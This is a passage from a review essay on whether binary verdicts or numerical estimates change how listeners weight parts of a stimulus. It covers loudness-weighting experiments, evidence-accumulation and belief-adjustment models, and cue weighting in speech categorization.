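Neither format made the weights more uneven overall. In Experiment 1, the coefficient of variation averaged 0.45 for verdicts and 0.54 for numbers (p = 0.331). In Experiment 2, it averaged 0.65 for verdicts and 0.40 for numbers (p = 0.296). The 0.65 falls to about 0.46 without S9, whose coefficient was 1.79, about what it would be if three of the twelve segments shared all the weight equally.

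This isn't strong evidence against a format effect, because moving weight from the end of a sound to the beginning can leave the coefficient unchanged. Estimation error also inflates the coefficient. With a typical amount of noise in their answers, listeners who weighted every segment equally would still have averaged a coefficient of roughly 0.35 in Experiment 1's number task, where the segments' levels were strongly correlated, and roughly 0.2 in Experiment 2's.

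The practical effect on predictions was small. Ponsot and colleagues compared two models of each listener's answers. One used only the equivalent level of the noise, the level of a steady sound with the same energy. The other also included the twelve segments.

| | Equivalent level only | With the twelve segments |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, verdicts (AUC) | 0.876 | 0.895 |
| Experiment 1, numbers (R²) | 0.740 | 0.749 |
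| Experiment 2, verdicts (AUC) | 0.838 | 0.871 |
| Experiment 2, numbers (R²) | 0.403 | 0.428 |

All of these gains were statistically significant except the one for verdicts in Experiment 2 (p = 0.115). More than half of that gain came from S9, and the other six listeners gained about 0.015 on average.

The gain for numbers in Experiment 1 was tiny because the 21-decibel range of average levels already explained most of the variation. Within each average level, adding the segments raised R² by about 0.07 to 0.08, which doubled it at 54 decibels and nearly tripled it at 61. But adding twelve irrelevant predictors to a model of 240 trials would raise R² by about 0.04 to 0.05, so more than half of this improvement may be an artefact. In tests on individual listeners that allow for the extra predictors, the improvement was significant for five of the seven at 68 decibels and for three at each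 of the other levels.

Overall level predicts loudness judgments fairly well in both formats. The weights describe a smaller influence, which is that some moments count more than others when two sounds have about the same overall level.

It's also unclear which format produced the unusual weights. Earlier verdict studies, which used sounds lasting about a second, usually found strong primacy and weak or absent recency. That pattern looks more like the weights from the number task in the new experiments than those from the verdict task. The team suspected that primacy was weaker in their verdict task partly because the sounds were longer and changed more slowly.

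*Non-uniform temporal weighting of intensity in audition and vision* (Oberfeld, Fischenich and Ponsot, 2024) cites a brightness study that fits this suggestion. People judging one-second stimuli relied most on the early part, but with three-second stimuli they also gave extra weight to the late part. If verdicts about sounds work the same way, the gap between verdicts and numbers might be smaller for short sounds. Ponsot and colleagues didn't test shorter sounds, but they also expected a smaller gap, because they thought listeners save effort in the number task by starting to choose a number early.

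No one seems to have replicated the comparison since 2016. Later studies of loudness weights have used only binary answers. Fischenich and colleagues examined background noise and sound level in 2019 and, in 2021, how the primacy effect interacts with level differences between segments. In 2024, two of the three original researchers compared loudness with brightness, but participants always chose which of two stimuli was more intense.

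### Other changes to the task

Researchers have changed several other features of the loudness task, and the average weights usually stayed similar, so a difference between binary verdicts and numerical estimates would be notable. But these studies used sounds of about a second, so their results may not apply to three-second noises.

In *The temporal weighting of loudness*, Oberfeld and Plank (2010) measured weights in two experiments with seven listeners each. In the first, listeners heard one noise per trial and called it "loud" or "soft". Six of the seven showed a primacy effect, giving extra weight to the first of the noise's ten segments. In the second, listeners heard two noises half a second apart and chose the louder one, and six of the seven again showed a primacy effect. The average recency effect was not significant in either experiment, although some individuals had a strong one.

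A fade-in also had the same effect on the weights in both experiments. When a noise got gradually louder over its first 300 milliseconds, listeners virtually ignored the fade-in and gave the most weight to the first segment at full level.

This evidence is informal, because Oberfeld and Plank compared the two sets of weights by eye and only one person took part in both experiments. They mainly wanted to know whether listeners ignored the fade-in because of something peculiar to judging one sound at a time. The listener who did both experiments relied heavily on the end of the sound each time, and again in a later experiment with one sound per trial. The pattern suggests a personal habit that persisted when the procedure changed, at least in this one listener.

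*Are Temporal Loudness Weights Under Top-Down Control?* (Oberfeld, 2015) found that listeners comparing pairs of noises gave more weight to the second noise than to the first. Within each noise, the weights followed almost the same pattern.

That experiment was mainly a test of feedback. Eight listeners alternated between two kinds of session. In one, they learned after every trial whether they had been right. In the other, they saw only the number of right and wrong answers after each block of 105 trials. The pattern of weights did not change significantly (p = 0.147), and the primacy effect remained. With only eight listeners, however, the experiment could have missed a modest change.

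There was in fact some sign of a change. Listeners were better at picking the louder noise when they got feedback after every trial, and their weights were more efficient (p = 0.005). Oberfeld calculated efficiency by taking the squared sensitivity (d′²) that a listener with no internal noise would achieve with the observed weights, and dividing it by the value for ideal weights. When all segments are equally informative, this simplifies to

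efficiency = 1 / (1 + CV²)

where CV is the coefficient of variation of the weights. Equal weights have an efficiency of 1, and weights with a coefficient of 0.5 have an efficiency of 0.8.

Listeners can become more efficient without their weights all changing in the same way. If feedback leads one listener to rely less on the beginning and another to rely less on the end, both become more efficient, but their changes partly cancel out in the average weights. The opposite happened in the comparison of verdicts with numbers, where the average pattern changed but the overall unevenness did not.

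Pedersen and Ellermeier (2008), in *Temporal weights in the level discrimination of time-varying sounds*, had found a much larger effect of feedback. Five listeners who got feedback after every trial weighted all ten segments almost equally. Five others, who saw only their percentage correct after each block, gave less weight to the middle of the sound, a significant difference between the groups (p = 0.001). But the weights also varied a lot within the groups. Of the listeners without trial-by-trial feedback, one relied mostly on the beginning and another mostly on the end. With five people in each group, some of the difference may have come from how the listeners were divided. Oberfeld avoided this problem by testing every listener under both conditions.

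In the first experiment by Ponsot and colleagues, listeners got block totals in one task and no feedback in the other. Neither feedback study compared these two conditions. Feedback might have evened out the verdict weights in that experiment, but it can't explain the result of the second, where listeners got no feedback in either task.

Listeners also emphasized the beginning of a sound when they judged annoyance instead of loudness. In *A comparison of the temporal weighting of annoyance and loudness* (Dittrich and Oberfeld, 2009), twelve listeners compared pairs of 900-millisecond noises on each quality. Both judgments showed a primacy effect, but only annoyance showed a significant recency effect. Oberfeld, Fischenich and Ponsot advise caution about this similarity because loud sounds also tend to be annoying, so the two questions may be nearly the same. However, listeners could tell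 the qualities apart in the 2009 paper's second experiment, where they judged noises with the same equivalent level but different depths of fluctuation to be equally loud but not equally annoying.

People can weight the parts of a stimulus very differently when judging less closely related qualities, even when every answer is binary. Oberfeld, Fischenich and Ponsot had eight people compare the loudness of noises and the brightness of rectangles, with the same timing and matched difficulty. The participants gave extra weight to the beginning when judging loudness and to the end when judging brightness. In a study the three researchers cite, people watching a series of dots relied more on the early dots to judge average size and on the late ones to judge average position. Those experiments changed the quality people judged, whereas Ponsot and colleagues asked about overall loudness both times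 and changed only how listeners reported it.

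## Explanations based on how evidence is gathered over time

Ponsot and colleagues had expected the same weights in both tasks, so they looked for an explanation only after seeing the results. The ear is unlikely to be the source of the difference. Auditory nerve fibres fire fastest at the onset of a sound and then settle down, which could give the beginning extra weight. But Oberfeld, Fischenich and Ponsot doubt that this fully explains primacy even in binary verdicts, because background noise changes the nerve's response a great deal and hardly changes the weights. Listeners in the second experiment also heard the same kinds of noise in both tasks, and the ear should respond to a noise the same way whether the listener will answer with a word or a number. The difference more likely arose in how listeners attended to the sound, combined its parts or chose an answer.

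### Choosing a number early

Ponsot and colleagues suggested that listeners try to save effort when they answer with numbers. Choosing a number from an almost unlimited range takes more work than choosing between two options, and these listeners had to do it hundreds of times. They may have made the task easier by starting to pick a number soon after the sound began, which would give the end of the sound less influence. With a binary choice, they could wait longer before deciding.

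On this account, the gap between the formats should depend on how long the sound lasts.

| Length of sound | Verdicts | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | Strong primacy (found in earlier studies) | Closer to the verdict weights (predicted) |
| 3 seconds | Slightly more weight at both ends (found) | Primacy without recency (found) |
| 10 seconds | Less primacy and more recency (predicted) | Primacy (predicted) |

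Ponsot and colleagues tested neither prediction and acknowledged that they had no direct evidence for the account. Testing the first would require numerical judgments of one-second sounds, but the later loudness studies described above collected only binary answers. The ten-second prediction would be the better test. We would expect a smaller gap for short sounds under many explanations, because the beginning and end are so close together. It would be much more surprising if people judging a ten-second noise still relied mainly on its opening when they gave numbers, but not when they gave binary answers.

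The data rule out the simplest version of the account, in which listeners always settled on a number after the first three segments and ignored the rest. Their weights would then have been much more uneven than they were. Listeners must have settled early in only some trials, or settled early and then revised the number as the sound went on.

The account also doesn't explain why saving effort should favour the beginning. The listener S9 based his verdicts on the last three segments, which also let him listen to only a quarter of the sound. A verdict is also, if anything, easier to settle early than a number.

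One way to test the account would be to tell listeners which kind of answer to give only after the sound has ended. They would have to listen in the same way on every trial, so the weights in the two formats should become more alike. If the difference remained, it would probably arise when listeners turn their impression of the sound into an answer. Ponsot and colleagues proposed distracting listeners at the beginning or end of the sound instead. If people giving numbers pay less attention to the end, a distraction there should affect their answers less than it affects binary choices.

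### Stopping at a bound

Many models of decision-making assume that people add up evidence as it arrives and stop when the total reaches a threshold, called a bound. A loud/soft task has two bounds, one for each answer. Once the total reaches either bound, the listener decides and ignores the rest of the sound.

Suppose a sound has four segments, and each is equally likely to be louder than usual (+1) or softer than usual (−1). The listener decides on "loud" if the total reaches +2 and on "soft" if it reaches −2, and guesses if the sound ends before either happens. Half the time, the first two segments agree, so the listener has already decided and the last two make no difference. When the first two disagree, the total returns to zero and the answer depends on the last two.

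| | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of "loud" if this segment is louder than usual | 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Chance of "loud" if this segment is softer than usual | 25% | 25% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Difference | 50 points | 50 points | 25 points | 25 points |
| Relative weight | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

A listener who waited for all four segments would give each a relative weight of 0.25. The primacy effect here comes entirely from stopping early, because the listener hears every segment equally well and counts each one in full until deciding.

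In this simple form, the model predicts primacy for binary verdicts. The loudness data fit that prediction poorly, because listeners showed a stronger primacy effect when they gave numbers. The model could still account for this if listeners set a higher bound for verdicts and so needed less evidence to choose a number. This might be true, but it explains very little without evidence of the bounds that is independent of the weights. Response times could help, but Ponsot and colleagues didn't report any.

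It's also unclear what a bound would be in the number task. A total of +2 may be enough to call a sound "loud", but it doesn't determine whether the listener should answer 40 or 60. Listeners would need another rule, such as stopping when new segments barely change their running average. Any sound eventually reaches that point, because each new segment makes up less of the average, from half for the second segment to a tenth for the tenth.

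We could tell these two stopping rules apart by sorting the trials by how the sound began. With two bounds, the late segments should matter a lot when the opening was close to the border between loud and soft, and very little when it was clearly loud or clearly soft. If listeners stop when their average has settled, the weight of the late segments shouldn't depend on how close the opening was to that border. Researchers could run this check on existing data, although splitting each listener's 900 trials would make the estimated weights less precise.

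### Evidence that fades

Early evidence may also fade while the listener is still adding up the rest. In a leaky accumulator, the listener keeps only a fraction k of the running total each time a new segment arrives:

new total = k × old total + new segment

By the end of the sound, the leak has multiplied each segment's weight by k once for every segment that came after it. This produces a recency effect that gets stronger as the sound gets longer. If k is 0.9 for quarter-second segments, the first segment of a one-second sound has 73% of the weight of the last. In a three-second sound it has 31%, and in a ten-second sound less than 2%.

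A leak, in which earlier evidence fades as new evidence arrives, could explain why listeners gave some extra weight to the end of a three-second noise in their binary choices, when earlier studies with shorter sounds found little or no recency. But a leak should affect both tasks, and the magnitude estimates showed no recency. Listeners may have picked a number early, before much of the evidence had faded. This explanation needs two mechanisms to account for one difference, and both can be adjusted to fit the data.

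A model can also combine a leak and a bound. If the total reaches a bound early in a trial, the beginning decides the answer. Otherwise, the end has more influence because the early evidence has faded. The average over all trials could then show extra weight at both ends, as the verdict weights did. Averaging over listeners could produce the same pattern if some rely on the beginning and others on the end. As Oberfeld, Fischenich and Ponsot point out, such models can produce many combinations of primacy and recency, so the shape of the weights alone is weak evidence for any one of them.

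Ponsot and colleagues also cited memory to explain why they thought slower changes in level had weakened primacy in their verdict task. Some memory experiments have found that an item's position in a list matters less when the items arrive slowly. But the levels changed at the same rate in both of their tasks, so the rate can't explain the difference between the tasks.

### Loudness and brightness

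If people have one general process for adding up evidence, it should produce a similar pattern of weights whatever they are judging. Oberfeld, Fischenich and Ponsot tested this by comparing judgments of loudness and brightness. Each noise or rectangle lasted about 1.2 seconds and changed in intensity ten times at random. The two kinds of trial came in random order so that participants couldn't settle into a separate strategy for each.

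The computer kept adjusting the difficulty of each task so that each participant was right about 65% to 75% of the time. If one task had been easier, its evidence would have reached a bound sooner and produced more primacy, so the weights could have differed between tasks even if the decision process were the same.

The weights still differed between the tasks (F(9, 63) = 7.41, p < 0.001). In the loudness task, all eight participants gave the most weight to the first one or two segments, though one had fairly flat weights and another relied slightly more on the last segment. In the brightness task, the first segment had the lowest average weight and the last had the highest. Individuals varied more in this task, and five of the eight showed a recency effect.

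The researchers also checked whether noise in the estimates could explain the differences within each person. The similarity between a person's patterns of weights in the two tasks ranged from 0.47 to 0.89, where 1 means the patterns have the same shape. For every participant, weights estimated from random halves of the trials in a single task were more similar than weights from the two different tasks. The same check would be useful for comparing verdicts with numerical judgments, because it can distinguish real changes in each rater's weights from noise, even if different raters changed in opposite directions.

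A single decision process can't be the only cause of both patterns, but it could still contribute if the eyes and ears supply it with different information. In a second experiment, eight new participants tried to detect changes in a single segment at the beginning, middle or end. For brightness, they noticed changes in the fifth and last segments much better than in the first two, which may partly explain the recency effect. But the second segment had carried far more weight than the first, even though participants were slightly worse at noticing changes in it. For loudness, they were best at noticing changes in the last segment, which had received little weight.

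How well people perceive each moment therefore explains only some of the pattern. The comparison would have been stronger if the same people had done both experiments. Every answer was a binary choice, so we can't tell from this study whether the same participants would have weighted the sounds or lights differently if they had given numbers.

### What the recovered weights include

*Psychophysical reverse correlation reflects both sensory and decision-making processes* (Okazawa, Sha and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes a moment's sensory weight, which is how strongly it counts when it enters the running total, from its decision weight, which is its overall influence on the answer. In the four-segment example above, the sensory weights are all equal, but the decision weights are not.

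The team simulated a million binary decisions for each version of their model, using sensory weights they had chosen, and then tried to recover those weights from the answers. When the stimulus had a fixed length and the simulated person stopped at a bound, the recovered weights declined over time even though the sensory weights were constant. A higher bound made the decline smaller.

The decline disappears if people answer at the exact moment they reach the bound and the analysis leaves out everything after that. For the basic model, with random evidence that favours neither answer, Okazawa and colleagues proved that

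K(t) = (2σ² / B) × w(t)

K(t) is the recovered weight at time t, w(t) is the sensory weight, σ² is the variance of the random changes in the stimulus, and B is the height of the bound. If B doubles, all the recovered weights halve, but the relative weights stay the same.

Perceiving a stimulus and making a response both take time, and the delay varies from trial to trial. What a person sees just before answering therefore comes too late to affect the decision, but the analysis still includes it, which makes the later weights look smaller.

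Okazawa and colleagues found such a decline in two experiments where people answered as soon as they were ready. Thirteen people judged the direction of moving dots, and nine judged which of two people a constantly changing face resembled more. The researchers fitted the answers and response times with a model whose sensory weights stayed constant, then used it to predict the recovered weights. The predictions explained 57% of the variation in the weights for the dots and 74% for the faces. Allowing the sensory weights to change over time did not significantly improve the model. The participants therefore seem to have counted early and late evidence about equally while they were still deciding.

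Other parts of the decision process can shift the weights in different directions. A strong leak reduces the influence of early evidence, while a bound that falls over time increases the influence of late evidence. These effects can cancel out and leave the weights flat. Two formats could therefore produce the same weights through different processes.

The loudness result could arise because listeners stop listening sooner in one format, which gives the opening more weight even if they don't hear it as louder or consider it more important. This would still be a real format effect, since the opening had more influence on the answer. Response delays are a less likely explanation because the sounds always lasted three seconds and delays, unlike early decisions, don't distort the weights if people answer after the sound has ended.

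All of these simulations and experiments involved binary choices, and the formula above requires two bounds. Extending the approach to numerical responses would require a model of how people decide that they have heard enough to choose a number. Response times in both formats would help researchers choose between such models, and some studies of speech have collected them.

### Revising a belief piece by piece

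Research on how people revise their opinions suggests that the timing of their answers also matters. In the best-known account, Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model (1992), people start from their current belief and adjust it as new evidence arrives. The model predicts that the same piece of contrary evidence will have more impact on a strong belief than on a weak one (Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues, *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*), and that favourable evidence will raise a strong belief less than a weak one (Ibrahim and Shehata, 1993, *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*).

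In a simple version, belief runs from 0 to 1 and each piece of evidence has a strength s:

- Favourable evidence: new belief = old belief + s × (1 − old belief)
- Unfavourable evidence: new belief = old belief − s × old belief

Suppose someone starts with a belief of 0.5 and gets one favourable and one unfavourable piece of evidence, each with strength s = 0.5. If the favourable piece comes first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If it comes second, the belief falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. In both orders, the later piece has more influence. The gap between the two final beliefs is s², so stronger evidence produces a larger recency effect.

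*Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reported experiments that support these predictions. People showed a recency effect when the evidence was mixed, and it was larger when the conflicting pieces were further apart. The effect persisted even after training to help people understand the task.

Hogarth and Einhorn distinguished between answering after each piece of evidence (step-by-step) and answering once at the end. They expected step-by-step answers to show recency when the evidence was mixed. For a short series of simple items answered once at the end, they expected primacy, because people would form an impression from the first item and then adjust it once for all the others. With complex evidence, they expected recency either way, since people would have to work through it piece by piece even if they answered only at the end.

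*Number averaging behavior* (1970) reported a result that fits the prediction for simple items. In two experiments, people saw a series of numbers and guessed the average only at the end, and earlier numbers influenced their guesses more. The task is quite similar to the number task with sounds, but the experiments had no binary version, so the primacy effect could have come from giving a number, from answering only at the end, or from something else about averaging.

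*The relation between order effects and frequency learning in tactical decision making* found order effects both in people's decisions and in their evaluations of their beliefs, with recency in the belief evaluations. But deciding what to do and reporting a belief are different tasks, so this doesn't directly compare two response formats for the same judgment.

Hogarth and Einhorn distinguish tasks by how often people answer, whereas the loudness comparison changed the kind of answer and asked for only one per sound. The belief-adjustment model therefore gives no direct reason to expect different weights for verdicts and numbers. It could still help if giving a number changes how listeners work through the sound. If they kept a number in mind and revised it with every segment, the task would resemble the step-by-step one, and the model would lead us to expect recency, which the numerical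 judgments didn't show. If they instead chose a number from the opening and corrected it once at the end, this could produce primacy. This second possibility is a milder form of the effort-saving account, and it fits the weights better than the idea that listeners ignored the rest of the sound.

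## Binary and graded answers in speech and number tasks

Speech researchers have also asked people to judge the same sounds with binary labels and on graded scales. Many of these sounds last less than half a second, so listeners would save little effort by choosing an answer before the sound ends. If the format changed the weights here too, an early choice probably wouldn't be the cause.

Many comparisons between response formats change the question as well as the form of the answer. When listeners hear a sound somewhere between "b" and "p", pressing one of two keys and marking a point on a line from "b" to "p" both answer the same question, but rating how good a "p" the sound is answers a different one. Apfelbaum, Kutlu and colleagues (2022), in *Don't force it! Gradient speech categorization calls for continuous categorization tasks*, point out that an unusual "b" might get a low rating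 as a "b" even though nobody would mistake it for a "p".

Changing the question can completely change the apparent weights. The main difference between "b" and "p" in English is voice onset time, the delay between the opening of the lips and the start of vocal fold vibration. It is about 10 milliseconds for an American "b" and 50 for a "p" (Kutlu, Kim and McMurray, 2025, *Longitudinal Changes in the Structure of Speech Categorization Across School Age Years*). Listeners may still hear a "p" at 20 or 100 milliseconds, but a less typical one. Ratings of how good the "p" is should rise and then fall as the delay grows. As with ratings of comfortable loudness, voice onset time could then get a weight near zero in these ratings, even if it decided almost every choice between "b" and "p".

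### Cue weights and slopes

In speech research, a cue is a feature that distinguishes sounds, and its decision weight is called a cue weight. According to *Perceptual Cue Weighting Is Influenced by the Listener's Gender and Subjective Evaluations*, as many as sixteen cues can separate sounds like "b" from sounds like "p" in English. One is the pitch at the start of the following vowel, which is higher after "p". When listeners give binary labels, logistic regression estimates a weight for each cue, as it does for each segment of a noise.

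Most speech studies report a simpler measure, the slope of a labelling curve. The experimenter makes a continuum, a series of sounds that changes in small steps from one category to another, such as from "b" to "p", and plots how often people choose "p" at each step. A steep slope means people's answers switch abruptly between the two.

The slope along one continuum does not measure a cue's relative weight, as three hypothetical listeners show. The weights are logistic regression coefficients, with both cues measured in standard deviations.

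| Listener | Voice onset time | Pitch | Relative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

If the experimenter varies only voice onset time, Listener B's slope will be half as steep as Listener A's, although they weight the cues the same way. B might have more internal noise. Listeners A and C will have equal slopes, although pitch counts for twice as large a share of C's judgment as of A's.

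Some continua change several cues at once. In the "beach" to "peach" continuum from *The consistency of categorization-consistency in speech perception* (Kim, McMurray and colleagues, 2025), voice onset time rose from 4 to 45 milliseconds while the vowel shortened from 146 to 107 milliseconds. Shorter vowels also suggest "p", so the slope combines the effects of both cues.

To measure the weights, experimenters have to vary the cues independently, like the segments in the loudness experiments. *Speech perception consistency facilitates initial lexical activation, but not speech perception flexibility* describes a suitable set of sounds, in which every combination of seven voice onset times and five pitches appears. Kapnoula, Winn and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating the sources and functions of gradiency in phoneme categorization*, introduced a way to estimate the cue weights and the steepness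 of the curve together. The principle is easiest to see if we rewrite the weighted sum as

S = s × (voice onset time × cos θ + pitch × sin θ) + c

The angle θ sets the relative weights of the cues, and s sets how steeply the answers change. Listeners A and B both have an angle of about 18 degrees, but s is 3.2 for A and 1.6 for B. Listener C has an angle of 45 degrees. If response format changed the relative weights, θ would change. A change in s alone would mean that people had become noisier or more decisive, or were using the scale differently.

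### The same sounds in both formats

Bidelman, Bernard and Skubic (2025), in *Hearing in categories and speech perception at the "cocktail party"*, had 21 listeners judge the same sounds in two response formats. The sounds were five vowels between "u" and "a", and five syllables between "da" and "ga". In some blocks, listeners pressed a key to choose one of the two labels. In others, they clicked a point on a line between the labels. The blocks came in random order, and listeners heard each sound 15 times in each format.

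Response format had no overall effect on the slopes (p = 0.64), but its effect depended on the type of sound (p = 0.002). The slopes were steeper for "da" and "ga" than for the vowels when people used binary labels, but about the same for both when they used the scale. The researchers concluded that binary labels encourage people to hear speech in sharper categories.

However, their tests may not have measured steepness. Before the analysis, they transformed each slope X with the formula

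√|X − mean(X)|

This gives the distance of a slope from the average and discards its direction. If the average slope is 0.5, slopes of 0.3 and 0.7 both become about 0.45. If every binary slope were above the overall average and every scale slope equally far below it, the test would find no difference between the formats. The p-value of 0.64 is therefore poor evidence that the slopes were equally steep, and the same problem makes the interaction hard to interpret.

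Answers on the scale took about 750 milliseconds longer than binary ones. Bidelman and colleagues attribute most of this delay to the equipment, since people can press a key faster than they can move a mouse to a point on a line. The delay is therefore not evidence that graded answers take more thought, which is an assumption of the effort-saving account of the loudness result. Differences within each format are more informative. In both, people were slower on ambiguous vowels in the middle of the continuum than on clear ones.

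A graded scale also doesn't guarantee graded answers. Fourteen of the 21 listeners placed their marks in two clusters, as if they were still choosing between two labels. The other seven spread their marks more evenly along the line.

*Beyond Categorical Perception* (2025), a preprint, compared the formats in 84 native speakers of Mandarin, a language in which a syllable's pitch pattern can change its meaning. Listeners judged eleven versions of "ba", ranging from a level tone to a rising one, ten times each in both formats. They used a mouse throughout, so the equipment is unlikely to explain any difference between the formats.

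The slopes were shallower on the scale (p < 0.001). But everyone used the scale first, because the researchers feared that making binary choices would affect later scale answers. In their pilot tests, scale answers did vary less when the binary task came first. The fixed order means that practice or tiredness may have contributed to the difference in slopes.

Even without an order effect, we would expect the two tasks to give different slopes if listeners heard the tones identically in both. If the tones are numbered from 0 to 10, a listener's impressions might scatter around the true step with a standard deviation of one step. With binary labels and a boundary at 5, this listener would call step 4 "rising" on 16% of trials and step 6 on 84%, a gap of 68 percentage points. If the same listener marked each impression proportionally on a 100-point scale, the two steps would get average marks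 of 40 and 60, a gap of 20 points. Halving the standard deviation would widen the binary gap to 95 points but leave the scale gap at 20.

In this example, the binary slope depends on the noise and the scale slope depends on how the listener uses the line, so a difference between the slopes isn't evidence that the weights have changed. The Mandarin continuum couldn't have revealed a change in relative weights, because its sounds differed only in pitch.

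### Graded perception or noise

Apfelbaum and colleagues argue that binary labels can't support the conclusion that a shallow slope is a sign of poor speech perception. Researchers have often drawn this conclusion, partly because people with dyslexia or language disorders tend to have shallower slopes. But someone who labels a sound "b" on 60% of trials and "p" on 40% may hear something in between each time and divide their answers accordingly. Or they may hear a clear "b" on most trials and a clear "p" on the others, because internal noise sometimes pushes the sound across the boundary.

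Steep slopes in binary answers are also ambiguous. A listener who hears fine differences but always picks the more likely label will answer "b" every time they hear a sound that is more likely to be "b". Their answers will look just like those of someone who hears only two categories.

On a scale, the first two listeners give different answers. If 100 means a perfect "b", the listener who hears something in between will mark the sound near 60 every time. The noisy listener will mark it near 100 on 60% of trials and near 0 on the rest. Both listeners' marks average about 60, but the noisy listener's have a standard deviation of about 49 points, while the other's barely vary. Binary answers can't distinguish the two listeners this way because the variance of binary answers depends only on their average.

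People judging Mandarin tones were more consistent on the scale than with binary labels (p < 0.001). However, among all sets of answers between 0 and 1 with a given average, binary answers vary the most, so scale answers would look more consistent even if people heard the tones no more reliably.

Some evidence suggests that binary slopes reflect noise more than graded perception. Apfelbaum and colleagues report that in Kapnoula and colleagues' 2017 study, people with more consistent scale ratings had steeper binary slopes, although this was only marginally significant. Consistency was unrelated to the slope of the scale ratings. In the Mandarin study, people who were more consistent in one format tended to be more consistent in the other (a correlation of 0.40), but their slopes in the two formats were not significantly related.

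Response format can change conclusions about how children's speech perception develops. Studies with binary labels have generally found that slopes get steeper with age, which suggested that children learn to hear sharper categories. Kutlu and colleagues followed 225 schoolchildren over four years and had them mark sounds on a scale. The slopes became shallower with age, and the children became more consistent. A decline in internal noise could explain both findings, because it would let children label sounds more reliably and report finer differences between them.

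The studies used different children and sounds, which could explain some of the contrast between them. But McMurray and others had already found a similar split within a single group in 2018. Among people aged 7 to 18, older participants had steeper slopes when they chose between labels, yet their eye movements showed more sensitivity to small differences within a category.

Apfelbaum's team favours the scale but acknowledges that it could change how people listen, perhaps by encouraging them to attend to small differences that they would ignore when choosing between two labels. The format would then affect perception itself and could well change the cue weights. There is some evidence against a general effect of the scale, because people who use it in a graded way for speech don't usually do the same when judging pictures that change from an apple to a pear. But these checks compare different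 materials on a scale, so we can't tell from them whether people attend to speech differently when they give binary labels.

### Secondary cues

Kapnoula and colleagues found in 2017 that people who give more graded answers on a scale also rely more on secondary cues, such as pitch when judging "b" and "p". Apfelbaum and colleagues cite later studies that agree, at least for some pairs of sounds. Listeners have more reason to use a weak cue if they keep track of how "p"-like a sound is than if they settle on a label immediately.

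The finding compares listeners with each other, so it doesn't show that scales make everyone use secondary cues more. Listeners who hear speech in a graded way may use pitch more in both formats, and switching someone from keys to a scale might not change their weights at all.

Kim, Lee and colleagues, in *Individual differences in speech perception*, collected answers that could test this. Forty-nine English speakers judged sounds between "deer" and "tear" that varied separately in voice onset time and pitch. They also judged versions of "desert" with the stress on the first or second syllable, which varied in vowel quality and pitch. Each listener gave binary answers in one task and marked a scale in another, with 147 trials per task for each pair of words.

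However, the researchers took the cue weights only from the binary answers, and used the scale to measure how graded each listener's answers were. Listeners whose answers were more graded relied somewhat more on the secondary cue to stress (a correlation of −0.35 between that reliance and the steepness of their scale answers, p = 0.06). This link didn't appear for "deer" and "tear". A correlation of −0.35 among 49 people would normally give a p-value of about 0.014, not 0.06, so the analysis may have used fewer people or included a correction. The correlation doesn't show whether a person's weights change with the format.

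Some studies change the question, the sounds and the response format together. In *Phonetic stability predicts individual differences in acoustic–phonetic cue weighting*, Crinnion, Magnuson and Myers (2026) played listeners sentences such as "The lion sat near the cub", in which the last word could sound like "cub" or "cup". Listeners pressed a key to choose between the two words. They could rely on the sentence's meaning or on acoustic cues such as vowel length. In a separate session, they rated isolated sounds from 1 to 7.

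Among the 67 people in the final analysis, those who relied more on the acoustic cues in the sentences also gave more consistent ratings. Lower internal noise could explain part of this, because it increases every coefficient in a binary model. But earlier studies found that people who relied heavily on meaning tended to rely less on acoustic detail. If listeners trade cues in this way, lower noise can't be the whole explanation. The result suggests that clearer hearing goes with greater reliance on sound, but it doesn't show whether response format matters, because the rating task had no sentences and so gave listeners no meaning to weigh against the sound.

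A direct test would present every combination of voice onset time and pitch in both formats, start half the listeners in each, and compare the angle θ between formats. Because the cues take only a few fixed values, an S-shaped curve would be a safer fit to the scale marks than a straight line.

The experimenters would also need to measure how much the weights vary within one format. In a study by Kong and Edwards that Apfelbaum and colleagues describe, people rated sounds between "da" and "ta" on a scale in two sessions about a week apart. Their reliance on voice onset time had a correlation of 0.67 between sessions. The same correlation between weights from binary labels and weights from a scale would therefore not indicate a format effect.

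### Averages, comparisons and prices

With numbers, the experimenter knows the exact value of each item, but an item's influence may depend on its size as well as its position. Take digits from 1 to 9, and let d be a digit's distance from 5. A simple model of its contribution to a judgment is

contribution = ±dᵏ

The sign is plus for digits above 5 and minus for digits below it. If k is 1, a 9 counts four times as much as a 6, as it should in an average. If k is 0.5, it counts only twice as much, so extreme values get too little weight. If k is 1.5, it counts eight times as much, so they get too much.

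An experimenter could ask people whether the average of a sequence is above 5, which of two mixed sequences has the higher average, or how much they would pay for a gamble on the numbers in a sequence. If k differed between these tasks, the response format would be only one possible reason. Comparing two sequences requires people to keep them apart in memory. A price can depend on a person's attitude to risk, since a cautious buyer may pay less for an equal chance of 1 or 9 than for a certain 5, even though the average is the same. A change in k between averaging and pricing might therefore come only from the change of question.

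To isolate the effect of format, the experimenter would always ask for the average and vary only whether people choose between "above 5" and "below 5" or give a number. People might also avoid extreme answers, which is easy to confuse with giving extreme digits too little weight. The experimenter can separate the two by comparing answers to two sequences with the same average.

| k | Total for 9, 5, 5, 5 | Total for 6, 6, 6, 6 |
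|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 8 | 4 |

Both sequences average 6. Someone who weights the digits correctly but pulls every answer towards the middle might answer 5.5 to both. Someone who gives extreme digits too little weight will rate the first sequence lower than the second. With binary answers, the same person will say "above 5" less often for the first sequence, provided their answers are noisy enough to vary. The experimenter can therefore look for the same error in both formats, even though the answers have different units.

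Of the comparisons discussed so far, only the loudness experiment asked the same people the same question in both formats and measured several weights in each. The Mandarin study found differences in slope and consistency along a single cue. Noise may explain much of the apparent conflict in the research on children. The link between graded listening and secondary cues probably involves real differences in weights, but between people rather than formats. These findings don't show whether the loudness result extends to speech.

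## Choosing between options and putting a value on them

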